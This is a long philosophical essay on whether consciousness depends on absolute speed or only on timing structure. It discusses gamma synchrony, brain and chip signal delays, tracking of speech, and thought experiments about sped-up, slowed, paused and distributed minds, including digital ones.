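For real brains, Bennett reanalyses measurements by Phillips and colleagues (2015) of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, in 15 primates from 14 species. Brain mass varied 148-fold, but the estimated time for a signal to cross along a typical fibre varied only 3.4-fold. If all the brains had the same shape and conduction speed, the crossing time should have varied about 5.3-fold, the cube root of 148. Larger brains therefore seem to have faster fibres, as Buzsáki and his colleagues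 suggested, but not fast enough to cancel the extra distance.

In four of the 15 animals, a signal took more than 25 milliseconds, the length of one 40 Hz cycle, to cross between the hemispheres by a typical fibre. A round trip would take about twice as long, so typical fibres in those animals can't support two-way exchange within one cycle. Faster fibres might, though even these took more than 5 milliseconds one way in ten of the animals. The measurements set a minimum length for any window in which the hemispheres exchange signals, but they don't test that minimum, which would require measuring the window independently in the same animals.

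### A brain and a chip

Estimates of the human integration window range from tens of milliseconds to seconds. If the window is a single cycle, θ is 1/*f*, and Bennett's limit for a hub equals Hunt and Schooler's distance per cycle. The table applies this limit to a brain 15 centimetres across, where signals travel at 10 metres per second, and to a chip 1 centimetre across, where they travel at half the speed of light.

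| | Brain at 40 Hz | Chip at 1 GHz | Chip at 100 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size *D* | 15 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Signal speed *v* | 10 m/s | 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s | 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s |
| Window θ | 25 ms | 1 ns | 10 ps |
| Largest size with a hub | 25 cm | 15 cm | 1.5 mm |
| Largest size with all-to-all exchange | 12.5 cm | 7.5 cm | 0.75 mm |
| Result | Passes for a hub, fails for all-to-all | Passes both | Fails both |

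The chip at 1 GHz passes by a wider margin than the brain, although its cycle is 25 million times shorter. A signal takes about 7% of a cycle to cross the chip, compared with 60% to cross the brain. The chip would pass the all-to-all test up to 7.5 GHz and the hub test up to 15 GHz. The brain's limits are 33 Hz and 67 Hz, respectively.

These results are sensitive to the assumed signal speed. Electrical resistance can slow signals in a chip's narrow wires to well below half the speed of light, the speed used in the table. At a tenth of the table's speed, crossing the chip would take 67% of a cycle at 1 GHz, so the chip would pass and fail the same tests as the brain.

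They are just as sensitive to the window. Bennett uses 50 milliseconds in his example, which allows a brain of up to 50 centimetres with a hub and 25 centimetres with all-to-all exchange. The brain then passes both tests. It fails in the table because of the assumptions that a conscious moment lasts one gamma cycle and that every part must exchange signals directly with every other. A synchrony theorist could reject either assumption.

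### Locking despite delay

Oscillators can synchronise without exchanging signals within a cycle. In 1991, Engel and colleagues reported that cells in the left and right visual cortex of cats could fire in synchrony with no average lag, although signals take several milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres. The synchrony disappeared when the corpus callosum had been cut. This suggests that nerve fibres produced the synchrony, and it weakens Hunt and Schooler's inference from short lags to electric fields.

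Zero-lag locking is possible because each side adjusts to the other. If the delays and oscillators are alike, nothing makes one side lead the other. Vicente and colleagues showed in simulations in 2008 that two distant groups of neurons can also lock without a lag when a third group relays signals between them.

Locking can survive even a delay of a full cycle. With a delay of 25 milliseconds, Yeung and Strogatz's equation still allows identical oscillators to run at 40 Hz in perfect synchrony, even though a round trip takes two cycles. A steady rhythm is predictable, so a signal from one cycle ago is as useful as a fresh one. The delay matters when one oscillator is disturbed, because the other can't begin to respond for 25 milliseconds. If the rhythms wander a lot in that time, the lock may fail.

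Phase locking alone therefore doesn't imply Bennett's limit with a one-cycle window. A theorist needs a further reason to think that unity requires exchange within each cycle. The account of short-term memory in which each gamma cycle holds a different item could provide one, because a signal that is a cycle late would arrive during the wrong item's cycle. If a conscious moment spans ten cycles, the parts have 250 milliseconds to influence one another, and a 15-centimetre brain passes both tests easily.

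Brains seem to use slower rhythms over longer distances in some cases. Kopell and colleagues (2000) modelled rhythms in the hippocampus and found that beta could synchronise across longer conduction delays than gamma could. This agrees with the explanation Gaillard and colleagues cite for their beta result. But Kopell and colleagues attribute the difference to the electrical currents that produce the two rhythms, so the longer cycle may be only part of the reason. Distance also can't be the only influence on frequency, since mouse brains are far smaller than human brains but have similar rhythms.

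### The ratio behind the limit

For a one-cycle window, Bennett's bound can be written as

*Df*/*v* ≤ κ.

The left-hand side is the fraction of a cycle that a signal takes to cross the system, so it has no units. Uniform rescaling doesn't change it, so a rescaled copy of a brain passes the same tests as the original.

The speed of light limits how fast a copy of the brain of a given size could run. It is 30 million times the 10 metres per second assumed for the brain, so a copy of the same size could run at most 30 million times faster, oscillating at 1.2 GHz. If the copy also had to reproduce the delays of fibres that conduct at 100 metres per second, the maximum would be 3 million times, and a copy running ten million times faster could be no more than 4.5 centimetres across. These engineering limits don't make a particular frequency necessary for consciousness.

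The most extreme case is a system that straddles the event horizon of a black hole. Jonathon Sendall's *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) considers this case for theories on which unity requires loops of influence to close within a limited time. Signals can cross the horizon in only one direction, so a loop across it can't close at any frequency, however low, and the effective round-trip speed, in Bennett's terms, is zero.

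A slower system can be larger. Bennett considers an ant colony 10 metres across in which influence spreads at about a centimetre per second, roughly as fast as the ants walk. Crossing the colony takes 1,000 seconds, which is a million times longer than a one-millisecond window, although Bennett puts the ratio at about a thousand. But if the ingredients are scent trails and divisions of labour that last for 10,000 seconds, the hub limit rises to 100 metres, so the colony's size doesn't rule it out. Bennett still doubts that a colony is conscious, because it may lack the necessary concurrency and the kind of self that his wider theory requires.

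None of this gives the frequency view much support. The bound sets a maximum frequency, which doubles if the system is half as large or its signals are twice as fast, but no minimum. A rule that consciousness requires 30 to 100 Hz would need both limits, and they would have to be the same for every system.

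## Speed relative to the environment

Limits on size and signal speed concern how the parts of a system relate to one another. On the relative-speed view, consciousness also depends on how the system relates to its surroundings. A simple measure is

*R* = *f* × *T*,

where *f* is the frequency of the system's relevant rhythm and *T* is the duration of the events it has to deal with. *R* is a number of cycles, so it has no units. The view holds that a system is conscious only if *R* lies within a certain range.

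It would be odd for consciousness to require such a ratio for no reason. The view has three versions, which differ in what the ratio is for:

- On the tracking version, the system's rhythms must follow events in the world, so *T* is the length of an event such as a spoken syllable.
- On the acting version, the system must respond in time, so *T* is the time available for a response.
- The combined version requires both.

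If a response takes ten cycles, it takes 250 milliseconds at 40 Hz, which is soon enough to catch a ball arriving in half a second. At 10 Hz the same response takes a full second, which is too late to catch the ball.

### Following speech

Speech is a well-studied example of tracking. Syllables recur at about 4 to 8 Hz across languages, according to *Neural frequency-tagging of syllables in naturalistic speech is sensitive to background noise*, and the loudness of speech rises and falls at about the same rate. Theta rhythms in the auditory cortex reset their phase when speech begins and then follow these changes in loudness. Researchers call this entrainment, meaning that an internal rhythm shifts its timing to match an outside one. *Sensorimotor Theta Oscillations Coordinate Speech Movements* notes that it is still unclear how much of the effect is entrainment and how much is a new response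 to each sound, and the two can look similar in recordings.

If the brain's tracking of speech is entrainment, Kuramoto's equation for two oscillators applies, except that only the brain adjusts. Suppose theta runs at 7 Hz, syllables arrive at 5 Hz and the coupling is 3 Hz. The coupling exceeds the 2 Hz difference, so theta locks to the syllables, about 42 degrees ahead of them. In a copy of the brain running ten million times faster, theta runs at 70 MHz and the coupling is 30 MHz, but the syllables still arrive at 5 Hz. The difference is now about 70 MHz, which exceeds the coupling, so theta can't lock. If the speech were also ten million times faster, theta would lock to it, again about 42 degrees ahead.

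The mismatch is just as large when measured in gamma cycles. A syllable lasting 200 milliseconds spans 8 cycles at 40 Hz and 80 million at 400 MHz. For the faster system, one syllable would last as long as 23 days do for a person, and the speaker would seem almost motionless.

Engineers could solve this with a buffer that records speech and replays it ten million times faster, so that each syllable lasts 20 nanoseconds and spans 8 cycles again. But the copy would get through an hour of speech in 0.36 milliseconds and then have to wait almost an hour for the next recording. Alternatively, engineers could add slower rhythms to the copy. If each band were 2.7 times as fast as the one below, as Monaco and colleagues report for mammals, about 16 extra bands would extend its range from 400 MHz down to 40 Hz. The system would no longer be a uniformly rescaled copy, but it could follow a conversation.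 The frequency of a system's fastest rhythm therefore doesn't determine whether it can track slow events.

An experiment with fast speech shows how changing the timing of the input can repair a mismatch. People understand recordings played at moderately high speed, but beyond about three times normal speed they get more than half the words wrong. Ghitza (2014), in *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations*, played strings of seven digits to eight students, who typed the last four. He sped the recordings up by as much as eight times and cut them into short packets with gaps in between. Comprehension improved, and the best rate at every speed tested was about nine packets per second, with roughly one original syllable in each. At eight times normal speed, a 200-millisecond syllable would become 25 milliseconds of sound followed by a gap of about 86 milliseconds.

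Nine per second is close to the upper limit of theta in the auditory cortex, and Ghitza concludes that theta sets the limit on comprehension. He did not record brain activity, so he inferred this from the similarity of the two rates. Nothing suggests that the students lost consciousness when the digits came too fast, and they presumably heard them as babble.

Tracking also seems to work better when the brain's rhythms are faster than the input than when they are slower. *Differential contributions of synaptic and intrinsic inhibitory currents to speech segmentation* cites magnetic recordings in which people understood speech well when their cortical rhythms were at least as fast as the speech, and less well when the rhythms were slower.

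### When timing is part of the task

Ritchie and Klein argue in *Computing in the nick of time* that correct timing is part of some computational tasks. For these tasks, they reject the common view among philosophers that a computation succeeds if it produces the right output, however long it takes. Their example is *Pac-Man* on the Atari 2600, an early home games console.

The console had no dedicated video memory, so it had to compose the picture while the television was drawing it, at one line every 63.6 microseconds. Its graphics chip was designed for backgrounds whose left and right halves mirrored each other. Once a player had eaten dots on one side only, the program had to set the left half before the line began and then change the settings just before the beam reached the middle of the screen. A late change would put the wrong pattern on the right, and an early one would spoil the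 left. Being too fast was therefore as bad as being too slow. This is a hard deadline, where a miss counts as total failure. (After a firm deadline a result is useless, though a system can afford to miss some, and after a soft deadline a result only loses value.)

Ritchie and Klein reject the objection that timing is a detail of how engineers implement a computation. They argue that the deadlines help to define what the console has to do, so an explanation that omits them hasn't explained how it plays the game. Another objection is that the required time can become part of the answer. Instead of computing *A*, the machine computes the pair (*A*, *T*), where *T* is the time at which *A* is due, and this computation has no timing requirement of its own. They reply that knowing when an output is due doesn't explain how a system reliably delivers it on time.

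Both replies are convincing for the console, but neither makes 63.6 microseconds special. If the console and the television both ran ten million times faster, each line would take 6.36 picoseconds and the game would work as before. If only the console ran faster, it could still succeed by counting off the extra time before each change, whereas a console that was too slow would make its changes late. The acting version therefore sets a minimum speed for a given environment but no maximum, as long as the system can keep time on the scale of its surroundings.

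Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain may be a computing system with deadlines of this kind, but they make no claim about consciousness. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) discuss the argument in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to consciousness in digital systems. They think it calls for a richer notion of computation, and that someone who accepts it can still hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness. To get from the console to the relative-speed view, one must also assume that being conscious is at least partly a matter of performing tasks with deadlines. Although catching a ball is clearly such a task, it is much less clear that seeing a ball is.

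### Cognition in real time

The philosopher Tim van Gelder and Robert Port objected to computer models of the mind because these models specify the order of mental steps but not how long each step takes, whereas cognitive processes "always unfold in real time". They proposed modeling the mind with equations for continuous change instead.

Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, separates two readings of this claim. On the first, a thinker is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. Weiskopf replies that the brain's physical state keeps changing, but many of these changes may make no cognitive difference. On the second, the speed of mental processes affects how well a creature copes. For example, someone who takes too long to work out one sentence will miss the next. Weiskopf accepts this, but denies that everything that matters to a creature's success also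 determines which mental states it is in. On his account, dividing 256 by 16 is the same mental process whether it happens quickly or slowly.

Weiskopf also describes an experiment in which Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At low rates they could move them either in phase or in antiphase, but above a certain rate antiphase movement suddenly gave way to movement in phase. The change of speed altered the phase relations, but this need not favour the frequency view, because the metronome sped up while the nerves and muscles did not. In a body that was uniformly ten times faster, the switch should come at ten times the rate.

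Supporters of the enactive view give the environment a larger role. Thompson and Cosmelli (2012), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, describe consciousness as a process in which a living body regulates itself while interacting with its surroundings. On their account, perceiving something is taking part in that interaction rather than being in an internal state caused by the world. To keep a brain working normally, they argue, a vat would have to adjust the blood supply from moment to moment to suit the brain's activity, and have sensors and moving parts that the brain could control. They conclude that any adequate vat would be a surrogate body.

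Andy Clark used speed to argue for the opposite conclusion, that the processes that produce experience must be inside the brain. If experience depends on synchrony precise to the millisecond, he argued, the body responds too slowly to take part. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light passes through the eye much faster than the brain builds up correlated activity. That answers the point for incoming light but not for movements of the eyes and limbs, which are the slow part of the loop. Their better reply is that fast synchrony may be necessary for perception without being sufficient. They also object that Clark explains only the fleeting contents of experience and neglects the slowly changing background state of being awake. Vold, in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, argues that the appeal to speed would fail given foreseeable technology.

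The vat argument supports a match in speed between brain and body at least as strongly as one between brain and world. A brain working ten million times faster on an ordinary blood supply would run out of oxygen almost at once. If the body sped up by the same factor, the two could keep regulating each other, however slow outside events were by comparison. Someone who holds the structure-only view could accept this by counting the body as part of the system that must be rescaled.

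### Experience without tracking or action

Dreams are a problem for the tracking version. Sounds did not reset the 40 Hz rhythm that Llinás and Ribary recorded in REM sleep, yet people dream vividly in that state. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* calls such states disconnected, because their contents seldom relate to what the senses receive. In a connected state, such as ordinary waking, incoming signals shape experience.

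Anaesthetics can also produce disconnected experience. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (Valli, Radek and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 39 healthy men received one of the two drugs until they stopped responding to spoken sentences. The men reported experiences from the unresponsive period in about 70% of the 76 interviews that followed, compared with 64% of interviews after they woke from non-REM sleep. Most experiences under the drugs included something from the research setting, but usually something the men had encountered before they became unresponsive. They rarely reported anything that had happened around them while they were unresponsive.

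These figures depend on memory. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies with almost 88,000 participants. Dream recall was often 40–80% in experiments but typically only 3–8% in large clinical trials, probably because their methods differed. Some of the dreams may have occurred as the drug wore off, and a few contained elements of the operating theatre, so disconnection may not always be complete. But the tracking version fails if even one of these people had an experience while their brain was not following events outside. A defender would have to deny that dreams are experiences or claim that every dreamer is tracking something.

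Surgical patients provide a test of the acting version. Anaesthetists often give drugs that paralyse the muscles, and in the isolated forearm technique they keep these drugs out of one arm. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis in which 393 of 1,131 apparently anaesthetised patients responded to a command at some point. Their responses are good evidence, though not proof, that they were having experiences. If the drugs had reached that arm too, the patients could not have responded, but it is hard to believe that paralysing one more limb would have made them unconscious.

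A defender could weaken the requirement so that a conscious system need only be able to track events and act in time once its senses and muscles are working. Dreamers and paralysed patients would meet it, because their brains still run at a suitable speed for the world around them. But consciousness would then depend on a world that the system may have no contact with at the time.

### Fast copies and slow worlds

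The table compares a waking listener with four harder cases. In the last case, the world slows down a thousandfold, while the person's body and the light reaching their eyes keep their normal speed.

| Case | Gamma cycles per syllable | Tracks events? | Can act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking listener | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Dreamer | 8 | Hardly | Not until awake |
| Copy ten million times faster, in the ordinary world | 80 million | Only with a buffer or slower rhythms | Yes, if it can wait |
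| The same copy in an equally fast simulated world | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary person in a slowed world | 8,000 | Hardly | Yes, by waiting |

If the relevant environment is the one with which the copy exchanges signals, the copy in the simulated world meets every version of the requirement, even though the machine running it may stand in an ordinary room. An enactivist might deny that a simulated body is alive or that a simulated world counts as a world, but neither objection is about speed.

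Now suppose engineers disconnect the simulation and connect the copy to a microphone in the room. *R* jumps from 8 to 80 million. The copy can no longer hold a conversation without help, but its internal activity might continue much as a person's does in a silent room. The relative-speed view implies that the copy loses consciousness at the moment of the switch, but it is more natural to say that it has lost touch with its surroundings.

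In the slowed world, a syllable lasts 200 seconds. The person would see people frozen in mid-stride and would hear nothing intelligible. They could still look around, and their eye movements would keep changing the image on the retina at the usual pace. They would have to wait a long time to catch a ball. They would probably be frightened, which requires being conscious. People also stay conscious in common, less extreme cases, such as when they look at a mountain.

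If the world slowed while the person was asleep, the sleeper would not meet the weaker requirement either, because they could no longer track or respond to events at a normal ratio. The requirement therefore implies that a dream already in progress would stop being an experience even though nothing in the sleeper's brain or body had changed, which few people would accept.

A claim about development is harder to rule out. A brain might need to match the speed of its environment to become conscious, but not to stay conscious. If it grew up in a world that changed very slowly relative to its own activity, it might never learn to perceive objects or understand speech, and perhaps it would never become conscious in anything like the human way. Dreams can't refute this claim, because all dreamers have already lived in a world that changes at a suitable pace, but they don't support it either.

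The three original versions are much more plausible as accounts of perceiving and acting successfully. Following a conversation requires keeping up with it, and connected consciousness may require tracking the environment almost by definition. Even then, the requirement is a ratio between the rhythm's frequency and the pace of events, which any absolute frequency can meet. A 40 Hz rhythm gives eight cycles per syllable when syllables last 200 milliseconds, as does a 4 Hz rhythm when they last two seconds or a 400 MHz rhythm when they last 20 nanoseconds. The frequency for humans therefore depends partly on how fast people speak.

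## Arguments from minds that are sped up, slowed down or paused

Nobody can run a whole brain at a different speed, but philosophers can imagine it and ask what would follow. These thought experiments show what someone has to accept to say that a faster brain would or wouldn't be conscious, but they don't reveal which answer is right.

### The rescaling argument

Suppose that a brain, its body and everything around them ran ten million times faster. A person who stubs a toe and says "ouch" half a second later would have a counterpart in the fast world who said it after 50 nanoseconds. The argument that the counterpart feels pain too has four steps:

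1. If a brain and its surroundings all speed up or slow down by the same factor, the pattern of causes and effects inside the brain stays the same.
2. The rescaled brain therefore makes the same judgements about its experience as the original.
3. Nature gives no particular speed a special role in consciousness.
4. So the rescaled brain is conscious if the original is.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because someone could accept the first three claims and still hold that consciousness depends on speed, with no deeper explanation. To rule this out, a defender of the structure-only view has to assume that speed alone makes no difference to consciousness unless something in nature gives it that role. This assumption is plausible but already close to the structure-only view. The argument works better as a challenge to explain why the fast counterpart would feel nothing.

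### How exact the copy has to be

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that any copy could have exactly the same functional organisation as a brain. A copy may match a coarse description of what a brain does but not a finer one. Timing is his simplest example. If one process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, or two parallel processes are slightly less synchronised, the copy's organisation is only similar to the original's. He thinks there is no proper answer to how precisely a "perfect" duplicate would have to match the brain's timing.

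Godfrey-Smith criticises a well-known argument by Chalmers, who imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person goes on talking as before, and it seems odd to suppose that their experience is fading. Godfrey-Smith objects that the chips would not do exactly the same job. Small differences would accumulate and subtly change the person's behaviour, so nobody could assume that their experience stayed the same.

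Chalmers answers that noise makes a neuron's response vary at random, so a chip only has to respond in a way that the neuron might have done. But neurons also change as they work, and Godfrey-Smith argues that the effects of a substitution would therefore compound over time.

Synchrony theories are especially exposed to this problem. At 40 Hz, a chip that responds one millisecond late is about 14 degrees behind in phase. A patch of cortex running ten million times faster than its neighbours could not synchronise with them, so replacing neurons one by one with much faster chips would destroy the rhythm long before the last neuron was replaced.

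Uniform rescaling avoids this because it preserves the relative timing of the processes. Godfrey-Smith's argument therefore applies mainly to imperfect copies. Engineers can build only imperfect copies, so anyone who applies the structure-only view to a real machine has to say how closely its phase relations must match a brain's.

He also counts the total time a process takes as part of its function, and holds that if a process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience is slightly different. By that standard, even a brain that is uniformly sped up or slowed down isn't a perfect duplicate of the original, but it could still have experiences. His own theory gives synchronised oscillations a central role, and he allows that a conscious machine might not have to be alive or share the brain's materials.

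Chalmers's argument can be adapted to speed. If the whole brain and its surroundings were sped up by 1% at a time, it would take about 1,620 steps to reach a factor of ten million. If consciousness required a rhythm between 30 and 100 Hz, a person whose rhythm began at 40 Hz would lose consciousness at the 93rd step, when the rhythm rose from 99.9 to 100.9 Hz, but would go on describing their experiences as before.

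A defender of the frequency view could make the loss of consciousness less abrupt by proposing that it fades over a range of frequencies. The person's continued talk is also weaker evidence of consciousness than it seems. The philosopher Ned Block has objected that replacement arguments beg the question. If experience depends on its physical basis in the brain, changing that basis may change the experience, whatever the person says. Someone who thinks experience depends on frequency can make the same reply.

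### Algorithms and living time

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth questions whether a description that leaves out physical time can capture what matters about a brain. The standard definition of an algorithm specifies a sequence of steps but not how long they take, so a computer could wait "a microsecond or a million years" between two steps and still carry out the same algorithm. But time in living things is physical and continuous, and a cell decays if it stops repairing itself for long enough. Seth adds that conscious experience flows and does not jump from one state to the next.

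This is a strong objection to the view that only the order of events matters. But the structure-only view requires more than order, as the table shows.

| Change to the system | Same algorithm? | Same phase relations? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything runs ten million times faster | Yes | Yes |
| One signal arrives a quarter of a cycle late, with the order of steps unchanged | Yes | No |
| One component waits a million years while the others continue | Yes, if they don't need its output in the meantime | No |

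Seth's example changes the length of one gap relative to the others, which would ruin a pattern of phase locking. A rescaled set of physical oscillators keeps its delays in proportion and runs in continuous time. His point about algorithms therefore counts much more against stepwise computation than against fast oscillators. In his longer academic paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth lists fine-grained timing among the things that brains may depend on and that standard computation ignores. He also discusses analogue and brain-like chips separately from ordinary computers, and thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

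An ordinary computer that simulates oscillators is a harder case. It stores each phase as a number and updates it in steps, so the right ratios hold in simulated time even if nothing in the machine oscillates at the corresponding rate. Seth compares simulated minds to simulated rainstorms, which don't make anything wet. A defender of the structure-only view could agree with him about simulations and still hold that fast physical oscillators might be conscious.

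His point about decay needs a different answer. A brain slowed a millionfold would take almost twelve days to do what a normal brain does in a second. If decay continued at the normal rate, the slow brain would break down before it completed a thought. Uniform rescaling would slow decay too, so repair would keep up. But uniform rescaling is impossible with the same molecules at the same temperature, because chemical reactions have their own rates. Any real copy that ran millions of times faster would have to use other materials, and would probably not maintain itself as cells do. Seth cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to clear metabolic waste, which a silicon chip does not produce.

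If consciousness requires metabolism, a fast chip may not be conscious because it isn't alive, whatever its speed. An organism with uniformly faster chemistry would still meet that requirement. Seth acknowledges that he has no decisive argument that life is necessary for consciousness.

The flow of experience also doesn't show that the underlying process has to be continuous. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) points out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that an experience of something round need not be round. Similarly, an experience of something as continuous could have gaps. Herzog and colleagues' evidence that percepts may arrive one at a time gives this possibility some support, though the evidence is disputed.

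### Paused and very slow minds

If a computation stays the same however long its steps take, someone could pause it halfway through and restart it much later without changing it. Campero and colleagues quote several questions that one of them, Derek Shiller, has raised about such cases. If engineers pause a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience, does the experience stretch over the whole period, or does the subject feel nothing during the pause? And if a computer takes 1,000 years for each step and sits motionless for centuries at a time, do its experiences come and go?

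One way to approach the first question is to treat a pause as the limit of slowing down. The table shows how much normal brain activity would fit into an hour at different speeds, and how long a conscious moment that normally lasts 250 milliseconds would take.

| Speed | Frequency of a 40 Hz rhythm | Normal activity completed in one hour | Length of the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million times faster | 400 MHz | 1,141 years | 25 ns |
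| Normal | 40 Hz | 1 hour | 250 ms |
| A thousand times slower | 0.04 Hz | 3.6 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| A million times slower | One cycle in about 7 hours | 3.6 ms | Almost 3 days |
| Paused | None | None | Unfinished until the restart |

As the brain slows, less of its activity happens in each hour, and during a pause none does. The subject would not feel the 1,000 years pass, because nothing would happen in the brain that could register them. After the restart, the experience would continue from where it had stopped, and the subject could learn of the gap only from outside evidence, such as a calendar.

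It is less clear whether a moment interrupted by the pause has lasted 1,000 years. When a mind runs at a millionth of its normal speed and a moment takes three days, the structure-only view gives no reason to deny that the moment is going on throughout. A pause is different for a synchrony theory, because stopped oscillators don't influence each other. Their phases may be frozen in the right pattern, but so are the phases of two pendulums in a photograph. A synchrony theorist can therefore say that the pause interrupted the experience without prolonging it. This sharply distinguishes extreme slowness from a complete stop, but a process that is barely moving really does differ from no process at all.

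Physical oscillators are harder to pause than programs. A computer can store a program's state as a list of numbers and load it later. But stopping a pendulum halfway through its swing removes its velocity, so someone has to push it at exactly the right speed to resume the motion. The pendulum's own dynamics then no longer explain how it gets from one side to the other.

Like the computer with thousand-year steps, ordinary processors work in steps. A processor running at one gigahertz starts a new step every nanosecond, and some of its circuits settle and then wait for the next one. If its switching and waiting both slowed by the same factor, it would spend the same fraction of the time waiting. On the structure-only view, the slow computer's experiences therefore come and go only if the fast one's do.

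Shiller also asks what happens when one processor switches back and forth between two programs. Each program's steps still occur in the right order, with the other program's steps in between. If each program would be conscious when run alone, their experiences might remain separate, merge or alternate within a single subject. The definition of an algorithm doesn't determine which would happen, because it doesn't specify what the hardware does between steps.

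Campero and colleagues grade challenges to digital consciousness by how much they would rule out, and they put the claim that physical time matters in the mildest of three grades. Computational functionalism is the view that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness. The claim about time conflicts with the letter of this view, because the usual definitions of computation don't include physical time, but Campero and colleagues think it doesn't conflict with the spirit. A timing requirement would not by itself prevent digital machines from being conscious.

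If consciousness required a rhythm near 40 Hz, as the frequency view holds, engineers could build electronic oscillators that ran at that frequency. The requirement would therefore exclude only machines that ran at the wrong speed, though other objections to conscious machines might still succeed.

### A mind that runs on a billion people

The rescaled brain would make the same judgements about its experience as the original, but such judgements may be poor evidence. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) imagines a system that behaves like a person and may feel nothing. The government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and a simple task. Each citizen waits for a particular input to arrive while satellites display a particular letter, then sends a set output and changes the letter. Together, the citizens carry out the rules that, on one version of functionalism,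 describe a person's mind. The radios connect them to an artificial body, which for an hour behaves as that person would.

Block thinks there is reason to doubt that the system has any experience, but he doesn't base this doubt on its speed. He replies to the objection that it would be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge by saying it is "hard to see why the system's time scale should matter". He imagines intelligent beings so slow that they look almost lifeless. Time-lapse films show them telling one another that they can only make sense of humans by watching films in extreme slow motion. He thinks treating speed as decisive is crudely behaviouristic, meaning that it judges a mind too much by its outward behaviour. He adds that his argument requires only that a similar system could work at normal speed.

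If the citizens took a second over each step that takes a brain a millisecond, an hour of their work would amount to 3.6 seconds of thought. Campero and colleagues mention that the example could be read as a lesson about the spacing and timing of a computation's parts. In his reply, Block rules out overall slowness as the reason for his doubt, although relative timing could still matter. So Block, a leading critic of functionalism, agrees with the structure-only view about overall speed.

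But Block's example weakens the argument from judgements. If the artificial body winced and said it was in pain, he thinks the best explanation would be that its designers set out to imitate a person. The same explanation could apply to a rescaled copy of a brain, since someone would have designed that too.

But the rescaled brain would resemble a person's internally as well as in the behaviour it produces. In the Chinese system, the displayed letter and the input pick out one citizen at a time to act, so nothing corresponds to groups of neurons that fire in step. A synchrony theorist can therefore deny that the system is conscious, whatever its speed. In the rescaled brain, the words "I'm in pain" result from the same pattern of locking as in the original brain. If that pattern explains why the original produces those words, it also explains why the rescaled brain does.

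This still doesn't prove that the copy feels pain, because the copy, like Papineau's silicon double, would say the same thing even if it felt none.

### The luminous room

Physics does contain special speeds and frequencies, so the claim that no speed has a special role in consciousness needs some care. The speed of light is the same for every observer, and each kind of atom absorbs light at characteristic frequencies. Nobody has found a constant of this kind that makes 40 Hz special for consciousness. However, light seems to be a case in which frequency is decisive.

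*Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) uses an analogy with light to criticise John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies to questions he doesn't understand. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. When people objected that the room would be absurdly slow, he insisted that speed was irrelevant, since a slow thinker would still be a thinker.

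The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland constructed a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man stands in a dark room and waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but it stays pitch black. A critic in the 1860s might have concluded that Maxwell was wrong.

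The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly and are far too weak to see. Visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. If the man waves the magnet once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, roughly three quarters of the distance to the Moon. The Churchlands imagine the critic replying that "frequency has nothing to do with it", because the room already contains everything that Maxwell's theory says light needs. They use the story to argue that people's inability to imagine how symbols could produce understanding proves little, not to argue about how fast a conscious system must run.

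Supporters of the structure-only view can point out that the same laws govern the magnet's waves and visible light. The room looks dark because human eyes respond to only a narrow range of frequencies. Similarly, a mind might be conscious but too fast or too slow for people to recognise. The time-lapse films in Block's story would then be like a receiver that detects waves the eye can't see.

Supporters of the frequency view can reply that nobody could read a book by the light of the magnet. Light delivers its energy in packets, each with an energy of

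*E* = *hf*,

where *h* is Planck's constant and *f* is the frequency. A packet of visible light has enough energy to change the shape of a pigment molecule in the eye, which is the first step in seeing. A packet at one hertz has 500 trillion times less, and waving more magnets would add more packets without making any of them more energetic. Some effects do depend on absolute frequency, and experience could be one of them.

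The frequency of light matters to vision because the eye's pigment molecules need a fixed amount of energy to respond, whatever the light's frequency. In a uniformly rescaled brain, the cells that respond to the rhythm speed up or slow down with it, as though the eye had been retuned to match the light. The frequency view still lacks a counterpart to the pigment, something that would keep its original speed.

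No known law favours one speed, but this is only modest evidence against the frequency view, because no established law links patterns of phase locking to consciousness either. If a theorist already thinks that the pattern matters, however, the frequency view adds a requirement. Until someone finds evidence for that requirement, the simpler hypothesis is preferable, although it could still be false.

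### How long a fast experience lasts

Someone could accept that the rescaled brain is conscious and still wonder how much experience it has. A pain that lasts an hour in the original brain lasts 0.36 milliseconds in a copy running ten million times faster.

Mogensen distinguishes the objective duration of an experience, which a clock measures, from its judged duration and its felt duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but judges that it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. Felt duration is supposed to be part of the experience itself, as when time seems to drag.

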